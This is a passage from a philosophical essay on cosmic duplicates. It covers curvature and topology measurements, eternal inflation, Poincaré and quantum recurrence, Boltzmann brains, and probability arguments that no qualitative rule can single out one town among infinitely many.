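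Planck's data had earlier suggested a closed universe. Without the separate lensing measurement, they gave a curvature value of about −0.044, more than two standard errors from zero. *New results concerning the curvature of the Universe* (Khlopov, Krasnov and Novák, 2026) connects this to a known oddity in the Planck maps, which look more strongly lensed than the standard model predicts. Extra curvature can mimic extra lensing. In *The evidence for a spatially flat Universe*, Efstathiou and Gratton (2020) reanalysed the maps with a different statistical method and found them consistent with flat space. Adding the galaxy ruler gave 0.0004 ± 0.0018. The Atacama telescope's own maps also fit flat space, so a quirk in the Planck data is a better explanation than a closed universe.

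The 2026 results lean slightly the other way, towards open space. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, combined newer DESI data with the background light and got 0.0021 ± 0.0011. Omori, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SPT-3G D1*, used new lensing maps from the South Pole Telescope and got the same figure. If space were exactly flat, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seventeen. The two results aren't independent, because both rely on DESI's galaxies and much of the same background light. Without DESI, Omori and colleagues get −0.0048 ± 0.0048, which is on the closed side of zero.

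The size of the gap also depends on the method of analysis. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) gives a gap of 2.4 standard errors, which falls below 2 with another treatment of the Planck data. *Testing a Sign-Switch Cosmological Model with Curvature* (Dixit, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) fits one set of data with two theories of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. The standard theory gave 0.0032 ± 0.0012, and a theory in which dark energy once had the opposite sign gave 0.0001 ± 0.0014. A modelling error of a few thousandths would be enough to explain the whole lean towards open space.

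### Why a flat space can be finite

A flat universe can be finite. Khlopov and colleagues write that a flat universe is infinite, and many people assume the same, but Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026) call this a long-standing misconception in *The Topology of the Universe*. Curvature is a local property and does not determine a space's topology, which is how the space is connected overall. In some old video games, a spaceship that flies off the right edge of the screen comes back on the left. The screen is flat, but the ship's world has a finite area and no edge. A three-dimensional torus works the same way. It is a cube of ordinary flat space in which anything that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite face.

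Flat space can have 18 topologies, and only one of them is the space of school geometry, which is endless in every direction. In the others, you could travel in a straight line in at least one direction and come back to where you started. Open (negatively curved) space can also loop back on itself, in infinitely many ways. So even if the lean towards open space turns out to be real, space could still be finite.

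Light could also travel all the way around a space that closes on itself. If the torus were small enough, you could look out in one direction and see the Milky Way from behind, as it was when the light left it. Looking further, you would see it again at an earlier age. Copi and colleagues illustrate this with a single cactus that appears repeatedly in rows receding into the distance. They call the extra images of that cactus "clones".

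These images show the same place, not duplicates of it. If Ruth could see a second Harwick through a telescope in such a universe, she would be looking at her own town at an earlier date. Her sandbags would protect the town shown in every image, and if the river broke through, each image would show the flood once its light had travelled around the universe. A goal about this Harwick would be the same as a goal about every Harwick, because there would be only one town.

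Astronomers look for signs that space closes up on itself in the background light, which reaches us from a thin spherical shell centred on Earth. *Cosmic topology. Part Va. Information content of the observable Universe* (Mihaylov, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the shell's diameter as about 28 gigaparsecs, or 91 billion light-years. If the shortest trip around the universe were shorter than that, the shell would intersect its own image in a circle. We would see this circle in two different parts of the sky, with nearly the same sequence of hot and cold patches around it.

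Several teams have searched the cosmic microwave background for pairs of matching circles. One apparent match turned out to be a software error, and nobody has found a real one. The shortest trip around the universe that passes through Earth must therefore be longer than about 98.5% of the diameter of the shell from which this radiation reaches us, unless the trip runs close to the plane of the Milky Way, where the search is less reliable. A statistical analysis by the Planck team raised the limit to about 103% for certain topologies. Light has not had time to travel that far since the universe became transparent, so we can't expect to see an image of our own galaxy.

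These limits are weaker than they sound. They apply to trips that start and end here, and Copi and colleagues point out that in some flat topologies the shortest trip elsewhere could be a sixth as long or less. Even for a simple cubic torus, the limit allows a universe with less than twice the volume of the observable region. Planned satellites might extend the search to about 1.2 times the shell's diameter. Mihaylov and colleagues calculate that, for the two topologies they tested, a perfect three-dimensional map of matter could detect a closed-up space 25% larger than the background light can. Beyond that range, a finite flat universe would look exactly like an infinite one, so observation could show that space is finite but not that it is infinite.

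### How secure eternal inflation is

The case for infinite space therefore depends on theory, and the evidence for inflation is better than the evidence that it is eternal. Inflation stretches space so much that any curvature becomes hard to detect, as astronomers find. It also predicts that the early ripples in density should have nearly the same strength at every scale, and that matter and radiation should vary together. Calabrese and colleagues confirmed both predictions in 2025. Efstathiou and Gratton take the flatness of space as strong support for a long period of inflation.

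Inflation could have lasted a long time without being endless, though. The ripples astronomers observe come from a late stage of inflation in our part of space. Whether inflation continues elsewhere depends on how it behaved earlier and in places we can't see, and nobody has observed another bubble. Theorists believe in eternal inflation mostly because it follows from many models that fit the observations, but models without it might also fit.

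The lean towards open space would support the bubble version if it held up. At each moment, space inside a bubble has open curvature, and a little of this curvature could survive if inflation continued there only briefly. Copi and colleagues note that a smooth open universe can arise from an earlier period of inflation, but that nobody knows of a similar origin for a closed one. A firm finding that space is closed would therefore be evidence against the bubble version, and it would also show that our space is finite. For now, the measured curvature is too close to zero to tell whether space is open or closed.

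Some theorists think the universe started out finite. Copi and colleagues consider it very plausible, given current ideas about quantum gravity, that space began with a closed-up topology. Mihaylov and colleagues mention arguments that small spaces of this kind make good starting points for inflation. A finite start alone doesn't rule out infinite space later, because the bubble argument also works in that case. Ellis and Stoeger call it "a truly remarkable claim" that infinite space could arise from a finite universe in a finite time.

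Khlopov and colleagues argue that our universe must be closed. They cite a theorem that a flat or open universe with no singularity, such as a beginning at infinite density, must break a condition on negative energy unless it neither expands nor contracts. The theorem supports a closed universe only if there was no singularity and the condition always holds, and both are in doubt. They rely more on their own theory of quantum gravity, which works only in a closed universe and lets gravity act faster than light. That theory is unlikely to persuade many people who doubt that space is closed.

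### Duplicates in a finite universe

A finite universe could still contain duplicates if it were large enough, but the measured lower limits on its size are far below what duplicates would require. The smallest radius that Calabrese and colleagues allow for a closed universe is about $3 \times 10^{27}$ metres, whereas Tegmark estimates that the nearest copy of a single person is $10^{10^{29}}$ metres away. A closed universe at the measured limit would have room for 1,900 observable regions, which is too few for a second Ruth.

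No one could measure curvature precisely enough to tell whether the universe is large enough to contain duplicates. In a closed universe with a radius of $10^{10^{29}}$ metres, $\Omega_k$ would differ from zero only after about $2 \times 10^{29}$ decimal places. The natural unevenness of matter, roughly one part in 100,000 on the largest scales, would hide even curvatures far larger than that.

Inflation could produce such a universe without being eternal, but it would have to last an extremely long time. Physicists measure inflation in e-folds, each of which stretches space by a factor of about 2.7. About 60 are enough to explain why space looks flat. Stretching space to Tegmark's distance of $10^{10^{29}}$ metres takes about $2 \times 10^{29}$ e-folds. That distance is probably too large, but even if the nearest copy were only $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ metres away, inflation would need more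 than two million e-folds. Unless the universe began at an enormous size, duplicates require inflation that is either eternal or far longer than astronomers have reason to infer.

If the universe were finite and just large enough to contain duplicates, there might be forty Harwicks, for example, instead of infinitely many, which would avoid the difficulties of counting in infinite populations. But it would no longer be certain that some Harwick survives whatever Ruth does. All forty rivers could break through on the same night, and if only her sandbags held, hers would be the only Harwick left.

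## Recurrence in time, exact and approximate

The other Harwicks don't have to exist at the same time as Ruth's. A universe too small to hold two at once could still produce a second long after the first has gone. The arguments for duplicates in time assume endless time, rather than the endless space that the argument for duplicates in space assumes. They work best if space is limited, because a limited system eventually runs out of new arrangements.

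"History repeats itself forever" can mean any of four things:

- Time is a closed circle, so anyone who could travel far enough into the future would arrive at the present moment.
- Time is an endless line, along which the whole universe passes through precisely the same states again and again. This is exact recurrence.
- A system returns as close as you like to an earlier state, without having to match it exactly. This is approximate recurrence.
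- The universe settles into a cold, even state, in which random motion very occasionally rebuilds an arrangement from the past.

### The Stoics and the next Socrates

The Stoics, a school of philosophers in ancient Greece and Rome, taught that fire periodically destroys the universe and that each new universe unfolds exactly as the last one did. Ancient writers disagree about whether the Stoics thought the same people return. According to Alexander of Aphrodisias, the Stoic Chrysippus held that numerically the same things come back, so the next Socrates is the same person as the last. The Christian author Origen reports that the Stoics avoided saying this and said instead that the next cycle contains someone indistinguishable from Socrates, who marries someone indistinguishable from Xanthippe and faces accusers indistinguishable from Anytus and Meletus.

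Origen also mentions Stoics who allowed very slight differences between cycles. Few Stoics can have accepted this, because they believed that the same causes always have the same effects.

Eudemus of Rhodes had already noticed a difficulty for Chrysippus's position, in a remark that survives because Simplicius copied it into a commentary on Aristotle's *Physics*. Eudemus told his audience that if numerically the same things return, as some Pythagoreans believed, then he will again be talking to them with his staff in his hand, they will again be sitting there, and it is plausible to say that the time will be the same too. But if the time is the same, the "next" cycle isn't later than this one. Time is then a circle rather than an endless line, and Socrates lives only once. For Socrates to live again, Chrysippus needs the people to be the same in each cycle but the times to be different.

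### Nietzsche's argument and Simmel's wheels

Nietzsche is the best-known modern writer on recurrence. In *The Gay Science*, he imagines a demon announcing that your life will recur, as a test of whether you could bear to want it again. In his unpublished notebooks, he also attempts to prove that recurrence is real. He argues that time is infinite but the universe has finite energy, so matter can form only finitely many combinations, and the whole series of combinations must repeat in the same order forever.

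The conclusion would follow if there were finitely many states and each state determined the next. A universe with a thousand possible states must repeat one of them within 1,001 steps, and it then repeats the same loop forever. If time also had no beginning, every state that occurs would belong to the loop. The argument's weak step is inferring finitely many combinations from finite energy. Blanqui made the same mistake when he assumed that a finite number of chemical elements allows only finitely many combinations.

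Georg Simmel, a philosopher and sociologist of Nietzsche's time, found a simple counterexample. Three wheels of equal size turn on one axis, each with a mark on its rim, and the marks start in a straight line. The second wheel turns twice as fast as the first, and the third turns at $1/\pi$ times the speed of the first. The marks on the first two wheels line up only when the first wheel has completed a whole number of turns, $n$. By then the third wheel has made $n/\pi$ turns. For its mark to line up too, $n/\pi$ would have to be a whole number $m$, and $\pi$ would equal the fraction $n/m$. But $\pi$ is irrational, meaning it equals no fraction of whole numbers, so the three marks never line up again.

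The marks do come close to lining up again, however. After 22 turns of the first wheel, the third mark is about one degree out of line, and after 355 turns it is out by less than 0.004 degrees. Simmel's example refutes Nietzsche's proof of exact recurrence, but it also illustrates approximate recurrence well.

### Poincaré's theorem

The mathematician Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a large class of systems normally return close to their earlier states. His theorem concerns a system's phase space, an abstract space in which a single point gives the position and velocity of every particle. The states available to the system must fill only a finite volume of phase space, as they do for gas in a sealed box with a fixed energy. The motion must also preserve volume, which it does not do when there is friction. A cloud of neighbouring states may stretch into a long thread, but its total volume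 must stay the same.

If both conditions hold, almost every state returns infinitely often to within any distance of itself, however small. To see why, take a tiny region of phase space around the starting state, and let $B$ be the part of it that never comes back to the region. Follow $B$ forward and note where it is after one step, two steps and so on. None of these later positions can overlap. If two of them did, running both backwards would show some of $B$ returning to where it began. So there are infinitely many separate regions with the same volume $\mu(B)$, all inside a finite total volume $V$:

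$$\mu(B) + \mu(B) + \mu(B) + \cdots \le V.$$

This is possible only if $\mu(B)$ is zero. The exceptions are therefore very special states, such as a billiard ball that rolls up a bump at exactly the speed needed to come to rest on top.

The theorem does not guarantee that any return is exact. For example, a point that moves round a circle in steps of two fifths of the circle is back at its start after five steps, having gone round twice. If each step is instead $\sqrt{2}-1$ of the circle, or about 0.4142, the point never returns exactly, because $\sqrt{2}-1$ is irrational. It misses by 11 degrees after 12 steps, by less than two after 70, and by less than one after 169. Given enough steps, it comes as close to its start as you like. If the circle is divided into a thousand equal arcs, at least two of the first 1,001 positions must fall in the same arc. Because all the steps are equal, the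 number of steps between those two positions brings the point back to within a thousandth of the circle from wherever it started.

Quantum systems behave in much the same way. Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026), in *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, write the state of the universe as a sum of states with definite energies $E_k$:

$$|\psi(t)\rangle = \sum_k \alpha_k\, e^{-iE_k t}\,|k\rangle.$$

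The sizes $\alpha_k$ never change, and each factor $e^{-iE_k t}$ turns like a clock hand at its own steady rate. If there are finitely many hands and every ratio between the energies (measured from the lowest) is rational, all the hands eventually return to their starting positions together. If some ratios are irrational, the hands generally only get close to those positions.

A near return in quantum mechanics also lasts. The size of the mismatch after a time $T$ is

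$$\|\psi(t+T)-\psi(t)\|^2 = \sum_k \alpha_k^2\,|e^{-iE_kT}-1|^2,$$

and $t$ does not appear on the right-hand side. If the universe comes very near to its state at Ruth's birth, it will be equally near to its old state throughout the life that follows. In classical physics, chaos can drive the two histories apart, so the return would have to be extraordinarily close to reproduce even one afternoon.

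### Recurrence in a universe with dark energy

Poincaré's theorem does not apply if particles can fly apart forever, as they seem to do in an expanding universe. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind (2002), in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, argue that recurrence happens anyway. A cosmological constant is dark energy whose density never changes. It makes the expansion accelerate forever, so every observer is surrounded by a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach them. Dyson and colleagues assume that such a constant exists, that the region inside the horizon is a complete quantum system with finite entropy, and that it evolves by the ordinary rules of quantum mechanics. Under these assumptions, the region behaves like a sealed box of gas and must eventually return close to an earlier state.

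A small box of gas shows how the waiting time depends on entropy. If ten molecules move about at random and take up a fresh arrangement every second, they will all be in the left half about once in $2^{10}$ seconds, or 17 minutes. With a hundred molecules, the wait is about $4 \times 10^{22}$ years. Each extra molecule doubles it. In general, the wait for a state of low entropy $S'$ in a system whose usual entropy is $S$ is roughly

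$$T_r \sim e^{S-S'}.$$

Dyson and colleagues put the entropy inside our future horizon at about $10^{120}$ and the entropy at the start of inflation at about $10^{10}$. The wait for inflation to start again in this way is therefore about $e^{10^{120}}$. They don't give a unit of time, but the choice of unit hardly matters for a number this large.

That is the wait for another Big Bang of the same general kind. Each one differs from the last in its microscopic details, and most would never lead to Harwick. A near return of the entire quantum state would also bring the town back, but it would take far longer. Carroll and colleagues estimate that this wait grows exponentially with the number of independent states, which is about $e^{10^{122}}$.

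Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, object that there may be nothing left to fluctuate. In ordinary quantum field theory there are infinitely many independent states, so stray particles and radiation can cross the horizon and never return. The region inside then settles into a stationary state. A thermometer placed there would register a temperature, but the region contains no thermometer or anything else that changes with time. Gas in a box differs because its molecules keep moving even when its temperature and pressure are constant.

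They accept that recurrence follows if the region inside the horizon is a closed system with finitely many independent states. In that case the horizon absorbs the radiation and eventually re-emits it. The disagreement is over whether the number of states is finite, and no one can settle that without a theory of quantum gravity. Garriga and Vilenkin's second argument for finitely many histories depends on a similar limit, so anyone who uses it to argue for duplicates in distant space has some reason to expect near returns in time as well.

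Boddy and colleagues' objection also matters for duplicates in space. In many models, inflation continues forever because quantum fluctuations sometimes raise the energy that drives it. If a quiet vacuum has no such fluctuations, eternal inflation is less common than physicists have thought. Their conclusion depends on their preferred version of quantum mechanics, in which the quantum state always evolves smoothly and measurements are ordinary physical processes.

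### Whether dark energy is constant

The argument of Dyson and colleagues needs dark energy to settle at a constant positive value. But Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that the first three years of data from the DESI galaxy survey suggest dark energy is weakening. The cosmologist George Efstathiou told Schilling that the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but that he is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong.

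Other surveys have added support. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports the same tendency in a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovas. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the final results of the Dark Energy Survey don't quite fit the standard theory. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026) adds measurements of how gravity distorts the shapes of distant galaxies. The ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density is −1 for a cosmological constant. The combined data favour a value above −1 today, which would mean that dark energy is thinning out as space expands. But these results overlap, because the Hyper Suprime-Cam analysis also uses DESI's galaxies and the Dark Energy Survey's supernovas.

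The evidence that dark energy changes is weaker with some choices of data. Omori and colleagues combined DESI's galaxies and the cosmic microwave background with three collections of supernovas in turn, and two of the three combinations favoured changing dark energy by less than three standard errors. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) considers the possibility that free electrons scattered more of the background light on its way to us than usually estimated, in which case the background light and DESI's galaxies give no evidence of change.

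Even if dark energy is weakening, the universe could still recur, depending on dark energy's final density. Astronomers can measure only how it has behaved so far. The horizon's entropy is inversely proportional to that final density. If dark energy fell to a tenth of its present density and stayed there, the entropy would rise from $10^{120}$ to $10^{121}$, and the universe would take longer to recur. If it faded to zero, there would be no permanent horizon to limit the entropy, and the argument for recurrence would fail. If it became negative, the expansion could reverse and end in a Big Crunch.

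Dyson and colleagues suggest that our world has no true cosmological constant, because they find the consequences of recurrence so strange. A fading dark energy would fit that suggestion.

### Brains and towns made by chance

In the 1890s Ernst Zermelo used Poincaré's theorem to challenge Ludwig Boltzmann's account of heat. Boltzmann explained the growth of entropy, or disorder, by the random motion of particles, but if the particles' states eventually return, entropy must eventually fall again. Poincaré joked that seeing heat flow from a cold body to a warm one required only "a little patience". One of Boltzmann's replies was that the universe might be eternal and mostly at maximum entropy, and that we might live in a rare fluctuation away from that state.

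Arthur Eddington later pointed out the flaw, which is that small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, because the probability of a fluctuation that lowers entropy by $\Delta S$ is proportional to $e^{-\Delta S}$. Carroll and colleagues estimate that chance fluctuations in the distant future would produce working brains at a rate of about $e^{-10^{66}}$. The exponent is proportional to mass, so a town a billion times as heavy as a brain would appear at a rate of about $e^{-10^{75}}$, and there would be roughly $e^{10^{75}}$ lone brains for every town.

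Physicists call these lone brains Boltzmann brains. Some would match Ruth's brain for a moment, including an apparent memory of a week spent filling sandbags, but almost none would have a Harwick or a river around them. Schwitzgebel argues that if particles keep moving after the stars have died, their chance movements will eventually form a near-duplicate of our whole galaxy. Such a galaxy would contain a Ruth with a town to save, but she would be extraordinarily rare among the things that share her thoughts.

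Dyson and colleagues find the same problem on the scale of the universe. They estimate that $e^{10^{100}}$ detailed states look like our present universe, and that only $e^{10^{10}}$ of them could have come from inflation. The others come from freak histories. In a recurring universe, observers would much more often find, for example, the cosmic background radiation at 10 degrees above absolute zero instead of 2.7, with the chemical elements in their usual proportions, even though no ordinary history leads to that combination. Since our world seems to have had an ordinary history, they conclude that one of their assumptions is probably false.

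*Realism about the external world* (2026) explains why many cosmologists reject any theory that predicts mostly Boltzmann brains. If you accepted such a theory, you would have to conclude that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. Your memories of physics would then be false, and you would have no reason to believe the theory. Carroll calls this cognitive instability. It means that nobody could have good evidence for a theory on which they are probably a Boltzmann brain, though it doesn't prove that the brains won't exist.

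*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that cosmologists shouldn't reject theories on these grounds. An observer who gives simpler explanations a higher starting probability expects an orderly world, and so regards herself as an ordinary observer even if she knows the universe is full of Boltzmann brains. This may be a good reason for Ruth to go on trusting her memory, but it doesn't reduce the number of brains.

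Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, finds that even if dark energy decays completely, quantum uncertainty would still produce short-lived observers, known as Boltzmann brains, who outnumber ordinary ones. He proposes describing the universe as static, with particles that grow heavier over time. Heavier brains are exponentially harder to produce, so ordinary observers would outnumber them. But Shimon also holds that no measurement can distinguish this description from the usual one, in which space expands and masses stay fixed. If the two descriptions are equivalent, they should agree on how many brains form, so it is more likely that one of the counts is wrong than that changing the description solves the problem.

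### A universe that repeats exactly

Carroll and colleagues' own solution is to make recurrence exact. If all the energy ratios are rational, the universe can return to its low-entropy beginning long before chance has produced many brains. They simulated a toy universe with 111 independent states, divided into groups of 1, 10 and 100. The energies were random whole-number multiples of a basic unit. The toy universe started in the group of one, which has the lowest entropy. Its entropy fell back to that minimum once in each cycle and otherwise stayed near its maximum, with small dips.

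For the real universe, the cycle would have to be shorter than about $e^{10^{66}}$ to keep Boltzmann brains in the minority. The shortest plausible cycle is around ten billion years. Each cycle would contain a Big Bang, a long quiet period and a contraction that ends in the next Big Bang.

This requires very special energies and a very special starting state, and Carroll and colleagues say they have no idea why the universe would have either. They also lack a full account of how space emerges from the quantum state. But measuring the energies could never rule out exact recurrence. Any finite list of numbers can be approximated as closely as you like by whole-number multiples of some small unit, so measurements with any margin of error are always compatible with rational ratios. They are also always compatible with irrational ones, so no one could learn from them whether the next Ruth will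 be exactly like this one or merely very close.

### How many Ruths there are

If time is a circle, there is one Ruth, and she lives once. The flood a full circuit ahead is this same flood, so it is wrong to say that it happens again. There is no second Harwick that a goal could refer to, just as there is no second town when a space that closes on itself produces repeated images of one.

This reading doesn't work for near returns. If two states of the universe differ even slightly, they can't be the same moment, so the town in the later state is a second town. The woman in it was born to parents who lived later, and none of her memories come from Ruth's life. A Ruth formed by chance after the stars have gone out is also a separate person. In both cases there are many people, each of whom lives once.

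Exact recurrence along an endless line of time is harder to classify. Carroll and colleagues describe it as infinitely many identical copies of the universe, but add that one could equally treat time as a circle, and that the choice is "somewhat a matter of taste". Shifting everything by one cycle would leave every qualitative fact unchanged, so no observation could support one description over the other. If the choice is a matter of taste, then so is whether there is one Ruth or infinitely many.

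Chrysippus thought that one person lives many times. Most people would say that a watch taken apart and put back together is the same watch, which gives his view some support. But the watch survives because its parts do, and nobody could trace a person's parts through a fire that consumes the universe, or through a Big Crunch.

Schwitzgebel rejects the demon's claim that *you* will live again, by analogy with the duplicate on a distant planet. The analogy is imperfect, since the distant duplicate is somebody else partly because you are still here on Earth. The next Ruth arrives long after the first has died, when nobody else has a claim to be Ruth. So his argument has to rest on the lack of a special causal connection.

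That is convincing for chance fluctuations. In an exactly repeating universe, each cycle does cause the next in every detail, but the state of the whole universe produces everyone in the next cycle together. Ruth's life has no closer link to the next Ruth than to the next Ruth's neighbours. Ruth is connected to herself tomorrow by a living brain that carries her memories and intentions overnight, and nothing like that connects one cycle to another. On this view, Ruth can expect that a woman exactly like her will one day fill the same sandbags, but she has no reason to expect to be that woman.

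## Whether anything distinguishes one duplicate from another

Every description of Harwick so far has fitted other towns too. Ruth might think the descriptions were too short and that a long enough one would fit only her town. That depends on how far the match between the towns extends.

Two things are locally indiscernible if they and their surroundings match in every qualitative respect out to some finite distance. The other Harwicks in infinite space match Ruth's in this way, but may differ from it beyond the edge of what anyone there can observe. Those distant differences are also qualitative, because "has a cluster of nine galaxies 60 billion light-years away" describes a town without naming anything, even if nobody in the town could check it. Two things are completely indiscernible if they and their surroundings match in every qualitative respect at any distance.

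A row of fair, independent coin tosses, endless in both directions, is a good model for both cases. Each place in the row has one toss and stands for a region of space, and heads or tails stands for the history that unfolds there. The places are not numbered, and they differ only in the results of their tosses.

### Longer descriptions

If you describe a place by its own toss and the $r$ tosses on each side of it, the description contains $2r+1$ tosses and fits one place in $2^{2r+1}$ on average. With one neighbour on each side, that is one place in 8. With five it is one in 2,048, and with fifty about one in $2.5 \times 10^{30}$.

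However long the list is, if you cut the row into separate blocks of the same length, infinitely many blocks match it with probability one, for the same reason that infinitely many regions of space match ours. It is also true with probability one that every finite pattern occurs infinitely often in the same row. You can arrange all the finite patterns in a single sequence, starting with the two of length one, then the four of length two, and so on. Each has zero chance of occurring only finitely often, so the chance that at least one of them does is no more than a sum of zeros, which is zero.

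Widening the description by one place on each side excludes three quarters of the places that fitted before, but a quarter of infinitely many is still infinitely many. The remaining matches are just farther apart. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* makes this point about memory, saying that any increase in what you remember hugely increases the size of the universe needed to contain someone with exactly your memories. In the row, each extra toss doubles the number of places you would expect to search. An infinite row is always long enough, so Ruth can't make her description unique by adding any finite amount of detail.

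### Infinite surroundings

If the description could include the whole row, it would distinguish every place from every other. Two places have the same infinite surroundings only if sliding the entire row from one to the other leaves every toss unchanged, and the row would then repeat forever with a fixed period.

A random row almost certainly has no period. For it to have a period of three, places 0 and 3 would have to match, as would 6 and 9, 12 and 15, and so on (the numbering is only for the proof). None of these pairs share a toss, so each matches with probability 1/2 independently of the others. The chance that $m$ pairs all match is therefore $1/2^m$, which shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. The same reasoning gives every other whole-number period probability zero. Because the possible periods can be listed one by one, the chance that the row has any period at all is also zero. A similar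 argument shows that the row almost certainly isn't its own mirror image about any point.

So with probability one, any two places differ somewhere in their surroundings, usually nearby. Half of all pairs differ in their own tosses, and only one pair in 2,048 matches out to five places on each side. But whatever distance you choose, some pairs match all the way out to it and beyond.

Each place can even have a serial number based only on qualitative facts. The digits after the decimal point record the tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, starting with the place's own toss, then the toss to its right, the toss to its left, the second to the right, the second to the left, and so on. A place whose list begins heads, tails, heads, heads, tails gets 0.10110…, and no other place in the row gets the same number. (This assumes that left and right differ, as they would if the row had an arrow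 painted on it.) *Invariant colorings of random planar maps* (2009) calls a function of this kind an index function and uses one to choose one member from each of many finite groups. If the universe contained exactly forty Harwicks and had no symmetry, "the Harwick with the highest serial number" would fit only one.

The infinite row has no highest serial number. The highest conceivable one is 0.1111…, which would need heads at every place. The row contains runs of heads of every finite length, so some places have serial numbers as close to 0.1111… as you like, but none reaches it.

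### Why no rule selects exactly one place

A cleverer rule wouldn't help. Call a rule qualitative if it goes only by the pattern of tosses, so that sliding the whole row seven places to the right also moves the rule's choice seven places to the right. Let $q_n$ be the probability that the rule selects exactly one place and that this place is number $n$. Because the statistics are the same everywhere, a row and its slid copy are equally probable, so place 5 is exactly as likely to be the selected one as place 12, or any other. All the $q_n$ therefore equal a single number $q$. The rule can't select two different places as its only choice, so the probabilities add up to at most one:

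$$\cdots + q + q + q + \cdots \le 1.$$

If $q$ were one in a million, the sum over the first million and one places would exceed one. Any other positive value would also give a sum above one over enough places, so $q$ must be zero. The chance that the rule selects exactly one place is therefore a sum of zeros, which is zero.

Holroyd and Peres (2005) use this argument in *Extra heads and invariant allocations*, as part of a proof about pairing up places in a random row. They observe that if there were a rightmost place of a certain kind, its position "would take all integer values with equal positive probabilities, which is impossible". The argument doesn't require fair or independent tosses. Each toss could tend to copy its neighbour, for instance, as long as this tendency was equally strong along the whole row.

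A qualitative rule also cannot select exactly forty places, because the leftmost of the forty would then be a single selected place. "Leftmost" has no qualitative meaning in a space without a preferred direction, but Murphy (2017), in *Point-shifts of Point Processes on Topological Groups*, proves a more general theorem that covers ordinary three-dimensional space. Suppose a rule selected a finite number of points from an infinite collection, and every point in the collection sent out one gram of sand, divided equally among the selected points. Each selected point would receive an infinite amount. But when the statistics are the same everywhere, the average amount that points receive equals the average amount they send, which is at most one gram. So with probability one, a rule that selects only finitely many points selects none.

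Every place is unique, yet no rule can find one, because it takes infinitely many tosses to say what is unique about a place. *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) gives the standard result that any particular infinite sequence of tosses has probability zero, so an infinite description written before anyone tosses the coins will almost certainly fit no place in the row. A description copied from a place afterwards will fit only that place, but you had to be there to copy it.

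A finite sentence can also refer to the whole infinite row, as "the place with the highest serial number" does. But all the finite sentences of English can be put in one endless list, and each qualitative one has zero chance of being true of exactly one place, so with probability one, none of them is. However Ruth words her description, it fits either no town or infinitely many, unless part of it refers to a particular thing.

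The proof applies only if the rule has a definite probability of selecting each place. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption in mathematics, implies that there is a way to pick one place in every non-repeating row so that the chosen place moves with the row. The proof doesn't rule this out, because no such assignment has a definite probability of selecting a given place. But the axiom implies only that the assignment exists, and provides no procedure for finding the place. In *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (Black 1952), a character mocks mathematicians who thought that talking about this axiom would let them choose one member of a collection when they had no criterion for choosing.

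### Infinite space

The argument for duplicates in space already depends on the assumptions that every region has the same chance of each history and that distant regions are independent. Under those assumptions, the conclusions about the row also hold for space. A description of Harwick out to any finite distance fits infinitely many towns. Space as a whole, however, has no symmetry. A movement that left everything unchanged would have to carry the Sun and a few neighbouring stars onto other stars in the same arrangement, so the possible movements can be listed one by one, and each has zero chance of making everything else match too. Each Harwick therefore differs from every other somewhere in its infinite surroundings. If you divide space into infinitely many equal regions, each is equally likely to contain the one town that a rule selects. Those equal chances must all be zero, so no qualitative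 rule has any chance of selecting exactly one town.

The proof about rules needs only the assumption that the statistics are the same everywhere. Murphy describes this as a way of saying that no point is special. Knobe and colleagues rely on a similar claim, that the frequencies inside their growing sphere don't depend on where it is centred. If they did, the frequencies might be enough to identify a special location.

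The Harwicks differ only in what lies far away, and their inhabitants might eventually discover some of those differences. Garriga and Vilenkin suggest that, given enough time, people might travel to what used to be separate regions and compare histories. According to Knobe and colleagues, such journeys are possible if dark energy fades to nothing, but not if its density stays constant. If it fades, two Ruths might learn that they had been in different places all along. The journey wouldn't make either town unique, because each traveller would have infinitely many duplicates making the same discovery.

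### Coordinates and origins

Ruth can identify Harwick by its coordinates only if the origin is fixed first. If every point in space has coordinates, no two towns have the same ones, but coordinates are distances from an origin. "Place 1,000" in the row means the place a thousand steps to the right of place zero, and adding seven to every number relabels every place without changing any toss. A qualitative rule can't fix the origin, because it would have to select exactly one place. Ruth has to fix it by contact with a particular thing, for example by saying "count from here".

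Holroyd and Peres show that even someone who can see the whole of an infinite row of coin tosses may be unable to recover a lost origin. Suppose we pair each tail that has a head immediately to its right with that head, then ignore the paired tosses and repeat the process on the rest. If we continue indefinitely, every toss gets a partner with probability one. Now suppose a walker starts at any toss, stays there if it is a head, and moves to its partner if it is a tail. Someone who studies the entire row from the walker's final position will know that the walker started either there or at the partner, but will have no reason to favour one over the other. Holroyd and Peres prove that under any similar rule for walking to a head, no starting point is ever more than 50% likely, as long as the row around that head has the usual statistics.

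Physicists meet the same problem when they make predictions in a very large universe. *Born's Rule Is Insufficient in a Large Universe* (2010) considers two identical observers at locations A and B, neither of whom can find out which location is theirs. *The Xerographic Distribution* (2010) points out that a complete, deterministic theory may still not predict what *we* will see next, because it doesn't specify which copy of our data is ours. The paper therefore adds a probability that each copy is ours, the simplest choice being $1/N$ for each of $N$ copies. It avoids infinite universes, where this choice isn't available because infinitely many copies can't have equal probabilities that add up to one, for the same reason that no rule can select exactly one place in the row. Aguirre and Tegmark suggest that quantum uncertainty *is* an observer's inability to tell which of infinitely many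 identical systems is theirs.

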